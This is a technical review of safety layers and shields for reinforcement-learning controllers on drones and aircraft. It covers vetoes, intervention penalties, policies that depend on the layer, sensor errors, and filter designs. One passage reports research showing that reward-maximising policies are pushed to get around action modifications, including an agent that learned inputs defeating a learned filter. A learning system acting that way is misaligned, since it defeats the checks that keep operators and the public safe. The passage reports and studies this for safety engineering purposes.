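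### Which command earned the reward

Training with the layer on creates a credit-assignment problem. Suppose a drone is approaching a keep-out zone, and the policy can choose command A, to fly straight through the zone, or command B, to turn and pass beside it. Passing beside the zone earns 8 points, and flying through it would lose 100. The layer always replaces A with B, so the policy earns 8 points whichever command it chooses.

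The learning program keeps an estimate of the reward for each of two commands, A and B. Both estimates start at zero, and after each attempt the program moves one of them halfway towards the reward from that attempt. On the first attempt, the policy proposes A, the layer executes B, and the drone earns 8 points. The program could use this reward to raise the estimate for either A or B.

If the program credits A, the estimate for A rises to 4, then to 6, 7 and 7.5 on later attempts. B stays at zero because the policy has not proposed it. The policy chooses the action with the higher estimate, so it keeps proposing to fly through the zone. It will eventually try B through random exploration, and B's estimate will also approach 8, but this only makes the two estimates about equal. If the program credits B instead, B's estimate rises and the policy soon proposes B itself.

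The table gives the estimates after long training with plenty of exploration.

| What the program learns from | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | 8 | 8 |
| Proposed command, minus 1 point per veto | 7 | 8 |
| Executed command | 0 (never updated) | 8 |
| Choice from a list that omits A | 0 (never updated) | 8 |

Without the layer, A is worth −100, and none of the four methods gives a value near that. The drone never flies through the zone in training, so the program gets no data on the penalty for doing so.

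Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe a remedy left for future work, in which the layer would simulate the blocked command and add the estimated result to the training data. Another remedy is to let some exploratory commands past the layer. Brorholt and colleagues did this in their shielding experiments, where 5 per cent of steps were random and ignored the shield, although their aim was to improve the model behind it. Outside a simulator, bypassing the layer would give up the safety it provides during training.

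### Executed commands, penalties and masks

Learning from the executed command works in the example only because B earns a positive reward. If the reward for passing beside the zone were −2, B's estimate would fall to −2 while A's stayed at zero, so the policy would propose A every time. A neural network has no separate entry for A, so its estimate for A would be based on similar commands and may be just as wrong.

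Which command to record depends partly on the learning algorithm. An off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, can learn from commands that another controller chose, but an on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, assumes that the current policy chose every command in its data. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed command. Hamilton and colleagues tested both algorithms on a pendulum-balancing task. When they recorded the executed command, SAC scored about 985 out of 1,000 with or without the layer, while PPO scored 851 with it and 307 without it. PPO scored about 988 when they trained it in the other ways.

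Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning, an off-policy method, converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. That policy would avoid the zone even without a layer, but convergence requires the program to try every action repeatedly, and it can't do that if the layer always blocks A.

*Penalising interventions* favours B. In the example, any penalty above zero is enough to put B ahead, but the right size is harder to find if the layer turns more precisely than the policy can. Suppose the policy's own best turn earns only 7.5 points because it leaves more room for error. A penalty below 0.5 would then leave A ahead. A penalty of 5 is too large, because a long detour worth 4 points would beat a close pass that earns 8 but triggers one veto. If that veto was a false alarm, the policy learns to avoid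 safe airspace.

The penalty can also depend on the size of the correction. This helps with *action aliasing*, a term used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) for when the layer changes different proposals to the same action. If the layer limits the speed towards a fence to 8 m/s, proposals of 9 and 20 m/s both become 8 and earn the same reward, even though 9 was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the square of the correction is 144 times larger for 20 than for 9. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with such a penalty, though they note that it does not guarantee that the policy will propose only safe actions.

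A policy can avoid penalties by proposing safe commands or by finding unsafe ones that the layer wrongly allows. Langlois and Everitt show that methods that simply maximise total reward give the policy an incentive to get around modifications to its actions, and they cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Training against a flawed layer can therefore train the policy to exploit its flaws. A fall in the number of vetoes is an improvement only if breaches have not risen.

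*Masking* avoids the choice between A and B because the policy never proposes A. It needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of permitted actions, and Pranger and Könighofer used a version of PPO that does. They point out that correcting actions after the policy proposes them works with any algorithm but can bias what it learns.

Pranger and Könighofer tested masking in grid worlds. In the one with an opponent, the agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. They attribute the shielded agent's success, described earlier, to the shield, which let it learn the task instead of how to avoid capture. But an agent trained this way may be unable to avoid capture without the shield. They compared training with and without the shield, but did not remove it from a trained agent.

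*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides further evidence that a safety layer can help a policy perform its task. Its policies choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits reduce communication. On a simulated quadrotor, disabling the layer's override and penalty shortened the average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and made the quadrotor less steady. Because both were disabled at once, the result doesn't show which one was responsible.

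### When a permissive filter costs no final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety layer can block some commands without lowering the best score a policy can reach. The paper's "perfect" filter is maximally permissive, meaning it replaces a command only if that command could lead to an unrecoverable state.

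The policy trains as if the filter were part of the environment. Suppose its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in that filtered environment. Then, by the theorem, the policy flown with the same filter never breaks a rule, and its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any completely safe policy could achieve.

The best safe policy proposes only safe commands, so the filter never changes them, and the policy earns the same return in the filtered environment. No other policy can do better there, because the filter turns every policy into a safe one. The best return in the filtered environment is therefore the same as the best return of a safe policy without the filter. The tie between A and B does no harm while the layer is on, because the drone executes B and earns 8 points whichever command the policy proposes.

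The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, so it knows the whole set of recoverable states.
- Every training flight starts in a recoverable state.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the behaviour of the vehicle and its surroundings change over time.
- The filter is the same in training and in use.

Real layers rarely meet the first condition. In the earlier example, a layer whose only backup is a level turn intervenes 100 m from a fence, although the drone could safely continue to 50 m if it braked instead. If the best route uses that space, training cannot recover the loss. Traffic can violate the third condition, for instance if other pilots learn to expect the drone to give way. The theorem also concerns only the final result, so a filter could still slow learning.

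Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained each method five times with different random seeds. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre that ended in a stop, and it allowed no violations during training. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. With both filters, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

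On the circle task, the filter that simulated its fallback also sped up learning, probably because it removed the attempts that would have hit the wall.

### Policies that fail without the layer

The theorem doesn't cover flying without the safety layer. In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues tested that case by training 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, layer and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each policy 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off.

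The table shows how often one set of PPO policies docked successfully in two dimensions. The layer enforced speed limits by simulating a backup manoeuvre and switching to it when necessary.

| Training method | Layer on in test | Layer off in test |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 73% | 27% |
| No layer, penalty for breaking a rule | 91% | 93% |
| Layer, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Layer, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
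| Layer, learning from the executed command | 2% | 0% |

The policies trained with the layer and no penalty did well until the researchers removed the layer. Penalizing interventions reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it, possibly because the penalty was small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, while the policies in the second row lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit. At about 108 interventions a flight, the penalty totaled 0.11 points, compared with 1 point for a successful docking.

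Dependence did not always develop. In the three-dimensional version, policies trained with the same type of layer and penalty succeeded in 89 per cent of flights with the layer and 92 per cent without it. Results varied between policies that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a layer always risks dependence and that penalising interventions makes it less likely. They found that penalising breaches and training without a layer worked best overall. If the policy must stay safe during training, they recommend training with the layer and penalising interventions. But they judged the methods by performance with the layer off. With the layer on, the second and third rows of the table are almost equal.

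The study is weaker evidence about SAC, whose policies rarely docked under any training method. The reward values had been chosen for PPO.

A bad layer can also make a good policy fail. One layer for three-dimensional docking projected commands using a simulated backup. When the researchers added it to policies that had trained without a layer but with a penalty for breaches, success fell from 80 to 3 per cent, and the layer intervened at every step. Training with the layer did not help, as those policies also succeeded in only 3 per cent of flights.

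### Changing the layer or making it stricter

A layer may also change after training, for example when an operator widens a margin or an engineer replaces the backup manoeuvre. Brorholt and colleagues updated their shield while the agent was still learning. In three of their five environments, the reward fell after the first update, at 1,000 episodes, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield. A policy that stops learning once it is in use would not recover this way.

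A stricter shield can invalidate what a policy has learned. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the more rewarding road, which led to a breach in 40 per cent of episodes. Shields that looked 100 steps ahead blocked that road. There were no breaches, but the average reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1. They trained a new agent for each setting, but an agent trained under the looser shield would have had little reason to practise on the safe road, and might perform badly if a stricter shield later forced it onto that road.

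A small change can also make a task impossible. Suppose a drone has learned to fly through a corridor 30 m wide between two fences, with a layer that keeps it at least 10 m from each, leaving a lane 10 m wide. If the operator raises the margin to 15 m, the lane disappears, and a policy that has learned no other route will keep commanding forward flight while the layer holds the drone at the entrance.

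### Detecting dependence before deployment

The most direct test, which Hamilton and colleagues used, is to switch off the layer in simulation and compare the results. The comparison has to include breaches as well as success. In two-dimensional docking with a layer that used an explicit formula, policies trained without a penalty succeeded in 85 per cent of flights with the layer and 83 per cent without it. But with the layer off they broke a speed limit in an average of 155 of the 230 steps per flight, so they seem to have relied on it to avoid breaches. Policies trained with the penalty broke a limit in about 1 of 703 steps.

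Counting interventions is easier because it can be done in normal flight with the layer on, but the count can mislead. Two groups of PPO policies in the study each triggered about 136 interventions per flight. The first group had trained without a layer but with a penalty for breaches, and flew with a projecting layer that intervened early. The second had trained with a switching layer and no penalty. With their layers off, the first group broke a limit in about 1 step per flight and the second in 148. A high count may mean that the layer intervenes early, that the policy depends on the layer, or both.

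For an aircraft, the test should also start close to fences and other traffic. A policy that normally stays far from a fence may pass a test that begins in open airspace, even if it has not learned to turn away from one. Switching the layer off for a few seconds at random moments, adding delay to it and widening its margins would show how much change the policy can handle. These tests should be run in a simulator, because a policy that depends on the layer is likely to fail them.

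### If the layer is always present

One reply to the worry about dependence is that the policy's behaviour without the layer is irrelevant, because nobody plans to fly without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this view, assuming the filter stays on in use, and the theorem by Oh and colleagues supports it for a perfect filter.

The reply holds if the layer is correct and running whenever the policy needs it. An invented example shows how demanding that can be. Suppose an independent policy proposes a breach once in 1,000 flight hours, and a dependent one does so once a minute. The layer fails to stop one such proposal in 100,000, regardless of which policy is flying. The independent policy then causes a breach once in 100 million hours. For the dependent policy, the rate is

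$$60 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.0006 \text{ breaches per hour}$$

or one every 1,700 hours. To match the independent policy, its layer could miss only one proposal in 6 billion. If the layer fails for a minute at a time, the dependent policy will probably cause a breach in every failure that occurs near a fence.

A policy that depends on the safety layer is much more dangerous when the layer has a permissive default, which lets through any command the layer cannot judge. With a restrictive default, the layer blocks such commands, so the policy loses time but remains protected as long as the backup works.

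An operator also needs to know what to do when the layer reports a fault in flight. A policy that has passed the tests with the layer off could reasonably fly the drone home, but if the policy depends on the layer, a separate controller should land the drone at once.

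## When the safety layer has a wrong picture of the world

The proof behind a recoverability check assumes that the layer is given the vehicle's true state. In flight, the layer has only an estimate, built from sensor data, radio messages and a model of the vehicle. If the estimate is wrong, even bug-free software can allow an action that takes the vehicle across a fence, or block the action that would have prevented a collision.

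### When the drone's own position is wrong

An error in the drone's estimated position has the same effect as moving every fence. If the estimate puts the drone 20 m further inside a field than it is, the fence appears 20 m further away and the layer triggers braking 20 m too late. An error in the other direction makes the layer veto safe actions.

If the error has a known bound, the usual solution is a margin of the same size. The earlier examples allowed 5 m, but *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites errors of 10 to 60 m between tall buildings, which reflect satellite signals. In a square field with sides of 200 m, a 5 m margin leaves 90 per cent of the area usable, while a 60 m margin leaves 16 per cent. With the larger margin, a square keep-out zone 100 m wide becomes 220 m wide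 and covers nearly five times the area.

A second, independent position sensor can recover much of this space. Suppose each sensor is accurate to 5 m when it works properly. Two working sensors can then differ by up to 10 m, so the layer raises an alarm only when the difference is larger. If one sensor fails, its reading can be up to 15 m from the true position before the alarm sounds. A 15 m margin covers this case and leaves 72 per cent of the field usable. The alarm doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, so the layer then has to follow its default for missing data.

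The calculation fails if both sensors have the same error, which can happen when two satellite receivers on one drone are beside the same building. Safeguard, NASA's separate geofence unit, can avoid this by taking a second position from ground transmitters. Slow errors are also hard to detect. A check for sudden jumps would miss a drift of half a metre a second, which would put the estimate 60 m off after two minutes.

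### Missing and false traffic

A margin cannot compensate for an aircraft that the layer has not detected, because there is no position to put a margin around. False detections also cause problems. With a minimum separation of 100 m, one false report of an aircraft at the centre of the 200 m field blocks 79 per cent of the field. The layer may also steer the drone towards a real hazard to avoid an aircraft that does not exist.

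A second traffic sensor can reduce either missed aircraft or false vetoes, and the designer has to choose which. Suppose two independent sensors each miss one aircraft in 100 and each report a false one every ten hours. If either sensor can trigger a veto, the layer misses one aircraft in 10,000, but false reports come every five hours. If both must agree, false vetoes almost disappear, but the layer misses about one aircraft in 50.

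A safety layer may detect an aircraft but have the wrong position for it. Small drones commonly broadcast positions from their own satellite receivers, so the measured distance between two drones depends on both receivers. If each position can be off by 60 m, the layer must keep the drones 220 m apart by its own measurements to guarantee a true separation of 100 m. Each drone then blocks almost five times as much area. If both positions are off by the same amount in the same direction, the measured separation is still correct, but each drone's measured distance to the geofence is wrong.

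### Late data and a wrong vehicle model

A helicopter flying at 60 m/s travels 120 m in two seconds, so a layer that treats a two-second-old position as current needs 120 m of extra separation. If the message includes the time and the helicopter's velocity, and the sender's clock agrees with the layer's, the layer can calculate where the helicopter should be now. The remaining error comes from changes in velocity, and is at most 4 m if the helicopter accelerates at no more than 2 m/s².

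An error in the vehicle model affects every prediction of a backup manoeuvre. The drone in the earlier examples brakes at 4 m/s² and stops from 20 m/s in 50 m. With a heavy load it might manage only 3 m/s² and need 67 m. The layer can plan for the weakest braking it considers possible, but the drone must then start braking from 20 m/s 17 m earlier at every fence, even when it carries no load. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly plan for the worst case across a set of possible probability models, and their guarantee depends on that set containing the true model.

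Such allowances add up. Suppose the drone's position may be 60 m off, its true speed may be 22 m/s when the estimate is 20, its braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², and its response takes half a second. To be sure of stopping inside the fence, the layer has to order braking

$$60 + 22 \times 0.5 + \frac{22^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 152 \text{ m}$$

before it, instead of the 65 m in the original example. In a 200 m field with a 60 m margin on every side, the drone could never fly straight at a fence at 20 m/s. It would have to fly more slowly or get better sensors.

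### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so one bad reading could cause it to override the pilots.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 with a replacement sensor that had a 21-degree bias the airline had not detected (Bellamy, 2019). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on false data from one sensor. In both accidents, MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover. The crashes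 killed 346 people (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*).

Boeing had expected the pilots to correct a false activation. But in a simulator test recorded in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to one, according to CBS News. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds, Courthouse News reported.

The FAA (2020) identified three safety issues in MCAS itself: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the aircraft's trim. Boeing changed all three. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS now switches off unless both sensors agree, and that its total authority is limited. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX After Two Deadly Crashes* reports that the sensors may differ by up to 5.5 degrees and that MCAS can now push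 the nose down only once for each event.

Comparing two sensors is just as useful in a layer that supervises a learned policy, but the other two remedies work less well there. MCAS can switch off when its sensors disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, whereas a geofence layer that switches off leaves the policy unsupervised. The layer therefore needs a third sensor to resolve the disagreement, or a backup manoeuvre that depends on neither reading. A geofence limited to one intervention also could not stop a policy that keeps steering towards the fence.

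### Correcting the action or the observation

When navigation is poor, a safety layer can correct the policy's actions or its inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares these approaches in simulated delivery traffic. Each episode had about 65 drones on routes that crossed and merged. The drones cruised at 20 m/s, and once a second a learned policy on each drone chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. A near mid-air collision was defined as two drones coming within 100 m of each other.

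The policy had trained with accurate navigation. In the tests, each drone received an observation

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi$$

where $s$ is the true state and $\xi$ is a misleading state up to 60 m away in each horizontal direction and up to 2 m/s off in speed. The researchers chose $\xi$ to hide danger as well as possible, by making other drones appear further away and closing more slowly. $R$ is the severity of the degradation. At $R$ = 0 navigation is perfect, and at $R$ = 0.5 the position error can reach 30 m in each direction.

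Both filters began with the same worst-case estimate. Because the true severity $R$ is unknown in flight, they assumed a value $R_{\max}$ and treated each pair of drones as being as close together, and closing as fast, as that severity allowed. With $R_{\max}$ = 0.7, this reduced the apparent separation by up to 84 m.

The *action filter* applied the closing-rate barrier described under minimum separation to this estimate. It tested all three speed choices and, from those that would use up no more than a fifth of the remaining margin in one second, selected the one nearest to the policy's choice. The *observation filter* gave the policy the worst-case estimate and used whatever action the policy chose.

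Action filtering gave no measurable benefit at any assumed severity $R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max}$ up to 0.7, the filter changed relatively few actions. With $R_{\max}$ = 1, it overrode nearly every action when the true degradation was low, but the drones were no safer. The filter almost always had an acceptable action available, so a lack of options does not explain the result.

Observation filtering worked much better. The table gives near mid-air collisions per episode with $R_{\max}$ = 0.7, over 100 episodes for each setting.

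| True severity $R$ | Policy alone | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 m. But with perfect navigation, near mid-air collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The size of this increase is uncertain because it reflects only about two and eight events in 100 episodes, but an increase is plausible because the policy was reacting to conflicts that did not exist. With $R_{\max}$ set to 0.1, the filter gave little protection once $R$ reached 0.25, while setting it to 1 caused more false alarms when navigation was good.

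### Why a one-step check can spoil a good plan

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier condition compares the present with the next second. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and the action filter interrupted them. The observation filter changed only the situation the policy responded to and let the policy choose the sequence.

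An invented example, using the filter's rule with $\alpha$ = 5 s and no position error, shows how this can happen. Drone A is 250 m from a crossing, and drone B is 330 m from it on a path at right angles. Both fly at 20 m/s. If neither changes speed, A will cross first and the drones will come within 57 m of each other. A's policy proposes speeding up. Three seconds of acceleration would increase the minimum distance to 117 m.

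At first, however, speeding up makes the drones approach each other faster. In the first second it would lower $h$ from 103,400 to 81,200 m², and the rule allows no less than 82,700 m², so the filter makes A hold its speed. Two seconds later, even holding speed would break the rule, so the filter makes A slow down. By then it is too late to let B pass first at a safe distance, and the drones pass 72 m apart.

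In the real experiment, the action filter became less effective as the weight on closing speed, $\alpha$, rose from 1 to 10 s, and at 20 s it did worse than no filter. The observation filter did about equally well at every value. Part of the action filter's poor result may therefore come from this particular barrier.

The experiment has other limits. Zongo and Wei designed the barrier by hand and added it to a policy that had trained without it. The drones could not turn or climb, and they had only three speeds to choose from, so they could make only coarse corrections. The heading data was always accurate. Zongo and Wei compared the filters only with each other and with the policy alone, not with other kinds of safety filter. They did not measure how much flight time the observation filter added, although a policy that sees traffic as closer than it is will slow down more often.

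### What only an action filter can guarantee

An observation filter relies on the policy to respond correctly to what it is shown, so it will not help if the policy has never learned to avoid an aircraft that is close and approaching. An action filter can guarantee separation whatever the policy proposes, as long as its barrier is valid and the error stays within its assumed bound. Zongo and Wei accept that this guarantee may justify action filtering where a regulator requires proof.

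That guarantee holds only if the vehicle always has an action that satisfies the barrier. In the crossing example, $h$ was positive at the start, but the drones still came too close because A reached its minimum speed and had no acceptable action left. To guarantee separation for such a drone, a designer needs either a barrier that accounts for how slowly it changes speed or a simulated backup manoeuvre.

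The approaches can be combined. The policy could plan with the worst-case estimate, while an action filter intervenes only when no proven escape would remain after another second. The filter would then interrupt fewer plans. The combination would still need testing, particularly with good navigation, because the observation filter alone appeared to do harm in that case.

Training can also prepare a policy for bad navigation. Zongo and colleagues replaced a growing share of a policy's observations with misleading ones during training. In tests, near mid-air collisions stayed close to zero until about 35 per cent of observations were corrupted, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary policy. At 95 per cent corruption, the new policy had about 5 near mid-air collisions per episode and the ordinary one about 18. But whether an observation was corrupted was set separately each second, and Zongo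 and colleagues expect less benefit against an error that persists in one direction. They did not study late or missing broadcasts.

### Action filters built for uncertain positions

Other researchers have designed action filters for position errors. The strictest kind accepts a command only if it is safe from every state consistent with the estimate. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) present an efficient way to compute this in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*. In their simulations, their method restricted the vehicle less than earlier ones did. It can still leave a vehicle without a clear direction to steer around an obstacle. If the vehicle may be slightly left or slightly right of the obstacle's centre, steering left is correct for one position and wrong for the other.

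Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, propose a compromise. They split the barrier condition into a part $f$ that does not depend on the command and a part $g$ that does:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

An ordinary filter requires the right-hand side to be at least zero at the estimated state $\hat{x}$. Their filter requires

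$$\min_{s \in X} f(s) + g(\hat{x})\,u \geq 0$$

where $X$ contains every state that fits the estimate. The filter assumes the worst about the margin and the closing speed, but uses the estimate to decide which way to steer. A vehicle near an obstacle therefore gives it more room and still chooses a side.

If the filter uses an estimated position to choose a command, the guarantee may not hold, because the command may have a different effect at the true position. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate how much this difference could reduce the margin by which the command meets the barrier condition. If the margin is at least as large as the greatest possible reduction, the condition also holds at the true state. A second version trains a neural network to set the allowance for error. It runs faster and interferes less with the policy, but has no guarantee.

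Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around one obstacle. They ran 1,000 flights with each filter at each of two error levels, the larger three times the smaller.

| Filter | Unsafe flights, smaller error | Unsafe flights, larger error | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Barrier with a fixed extra margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
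| Barrier with an adaptive extra margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe from every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case margin, estimated steering | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Every flight with the two new filters reached the goal, but 2 to 3 per cent of flights ran out of time with the filter that required safety from every possible state. At the larger error, the new filters added less than a tenth of a second to a flight of about 4.5 seconds, compared with the ordinary barrier.

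The team also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot. The robot's own motion sensors underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot entered an obstacle's keep-out area in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier and in none with the learned filter. Ten trials are too few to show that the rates differ. The researchers had also set the filter's error bound to cover both errors, whereas an operator who does not know the bound would have to guess it.

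These results show that poor navigation does not make action filtering useless in general. They come from a much easier task than the one Zongo and Wei set, since one vehicle could steer freely around stationary obstacles. Running the new filters in the 65-drone simulation would show whether the problems there came from the barrier or from action filtering itself.

Position errors also affect layers that simulate a backup manoeuvre. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a layer that keeps the estimated state inside a reduced set, chosen so that the true state is recoverable wherever it lies within the error bound. Each new measurement can make the estimate jump, which caused rapid command changes near the edge of the set. Allowing for a larger jump than the one measured helped prevent this.

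### Obstacles outside the camera's view

A drone with one forward camera sees only part of its surroundings, even when the camera works perfectly. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested a safety layer for this problem on a simulated quadrotor flying through forests with a camera that covered 73 degrees. The policy was a neural network trained to imitate a planner, and it tended to repeat its last command.

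The layer stores the position of everything the depth camera has detected in the last 15 seconds, so a tree stays on record after it leaves the camera's view. The layer uses barriers to limit the drone's speed towards these points and allows at most 0.7 m/s in directions the camera can't see, except when the drone is retracing its own path. If the drone gets too close to a recorded point, the layer backs it up along that path and then moves it gently towards the next waypoint.

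Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the layer:

| Result | Policy alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

Five other versions of the policy improved by similar amounts. Lee had revised the layer after trying it on 36 of the missions, but the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1 per cent. The drone averaged only about 1.2 m/s, so the results give little evidence about fast flight.

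The first version of the layer caused many of the crashes in its trials. The drone crashed 11 times in 36 missions, and the layer was in control for ten of those crashes. In eight of the ten, the layer had replaced the policy's command with a movement into space outside the camera's view, and the drone hit an obstacle beside or behind the camera. Lee then made the escape manoeuvres slower and applied the barriers to them as well. The revised layer had nine crashes in the same missions, seven of them while it was in control, but almost all the collisions were now with obstacles in view.

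Delay probably contributed to the remaining crashes. The simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then approached the new speed with a lag of 0.5 seconds. The layer checks the barrier at the drone's predicted position 0.4 seconds ahead, which covers the initial delay but not the whole lag. An older braking rule in the same system came with a proof that the drone would stop safely, but Lee found that the proof did not apply because it assumed a faster response than the simulated drone had.

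The layer improved safety by changing actions, whereas the action filter in the delivery traffic did not. A plausible reason is that the forest policy usually failed on its own, so interruptions rarely disrupted a good plan. The layer also had information about obstacles that the policy lacked.

The memory would be less reliable outdoors. It records obstacles relative to the drone's estimated position, so 15 seconds of drift would put them in the wrong place. It also treats them as stationary. That is reasonable for trees, but a helicopter flying at 60 m/s could move 900 m from its recorded position before the layer deletes the record.

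## Evidence that the safety layer itself can be relied on

The case for a safety layer depends on the layer being simple enough to verify. Verifying it takes more than proving its software correct, because correct software can still receive a wrong position, send its command too late or order a turn that the aircraft cannot make. Engineers also have to look for faults in how the layer connects to the sensors, the aircraft and the people on board, and then check that the real aircraft behaves as assumed in the proof.

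### Have Leash, a planned test of a learned wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, looked for such faults in a planned flight test called Have Leash, before anyone had built the system. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety layer would project the network's commands onto the set of commands that maintained minimum separation and kept the wingman inside a geofence. The wingman would carry a safety pilot and would be either the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 used in the geofence tests, or a Learjet.

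Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers broken components, but also accidents in which every component works as designed and the parts interact badly. It has four main steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Have Leash has five losses, ranging from injury to a failed test, and six hazards, including loss of separation and leaving the permitted airspace.
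2. Draw a diagram of which parts control which others, with every command and every report that passes between them.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Find possible causes of each unsafe command and write requirements that would prevent them.

The third step covers four ways a command can be unsafe. A drone's braking command, for example, could come when another aircraft is close behind, not come when the drone approaches a fence, come too late, or end before the drone has stopped.

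The table lists the causes of three of the unsafe actions that the team found for the Have Leash safety layer. The first action has two causes.

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The layer sends a command that breaks a rule | It sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots | The layer's output must match the units and format that the next component expects |
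| The layer sends a command that breaks a rule | A position report is wrong | The layer must compare its inputs with past values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
| The layer sends its command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The layer must be able to finish within part of the slot |
| The layer sends no command when one is needed | Someone switched it off, then on again when the aircraft was already too close or outside the fence | The control panel must check for this and warn the crew first |

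A proof of the layer's software would miss the kind of fault in the first row. A command of 500 feet per second is 296 knots. If the next component reads it as 500 knots, the aircraft will try to fly 69 per cent too fast, even though both components work as designed. Real layers depend on such conversions. In the VISTA geofence tests, the pilot commanded pitch rate and roll rate, while the layer calculated load factor and roll rate. Singletary and colleagues explain that a separate Lockheed Martin module then turned the layer's output into commands for the control surfaces.

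The last row concerns the assumption, made in every recoverability proof, that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. The team found that this assumption could also fail during a flight, because the crew might need to set a new geofence that is too close for the aircraft to avoid. The team therefore required a check of the new fence before it reaches the safety layer, and assumed that the crew would change the fence only while the safety pilot was flying.

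STPA lists things that could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they will. Hobbs and colleagues left the acceptable rates of missed conflicts and false vetoes to be set later in the design, and they describe their requirements as early work.

Many of the requirements depend on the safety pilot. An error in the layer's own calculation can be covered by a duplicate calculation, a check that the result is reasonable, or a pilot who is ready to take over, and as the requirement is worded, the pilot alone is enough. To catch a faulty sensor on the wingman, the pilot compares the instruments with the view from the cockpit. The pilot also takes control if other traffic comes near, and watches for the lead aircraft's jet wash, which the layer ignores. These measures are sensible for a test flight, but an uncrewed aircraft would need a replacement for each one.

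### When one protection sets off another

Have Leash surrounds the network with three protections. The safety layer enforces separation and the geofence. The test aircraft's envelope protection monitor tracks values such as angle of attack, sideslip, load factor and roll rate. If any of these passes its limit, the monitor disconnects both the network and the safety layer and gives control to the safety pilot. The pilot can also take over at any time.

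The monitor can therefore disconnect the safety layer just when the aircraft needs it, even if both are working as designed. Suppose the wingman is closing on the lead aircraft and the layer commands a hard turn. If the turn exceeds the monitor's load limit, the monitor disconnects the layer mid-turn, and the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already too close to the lead.

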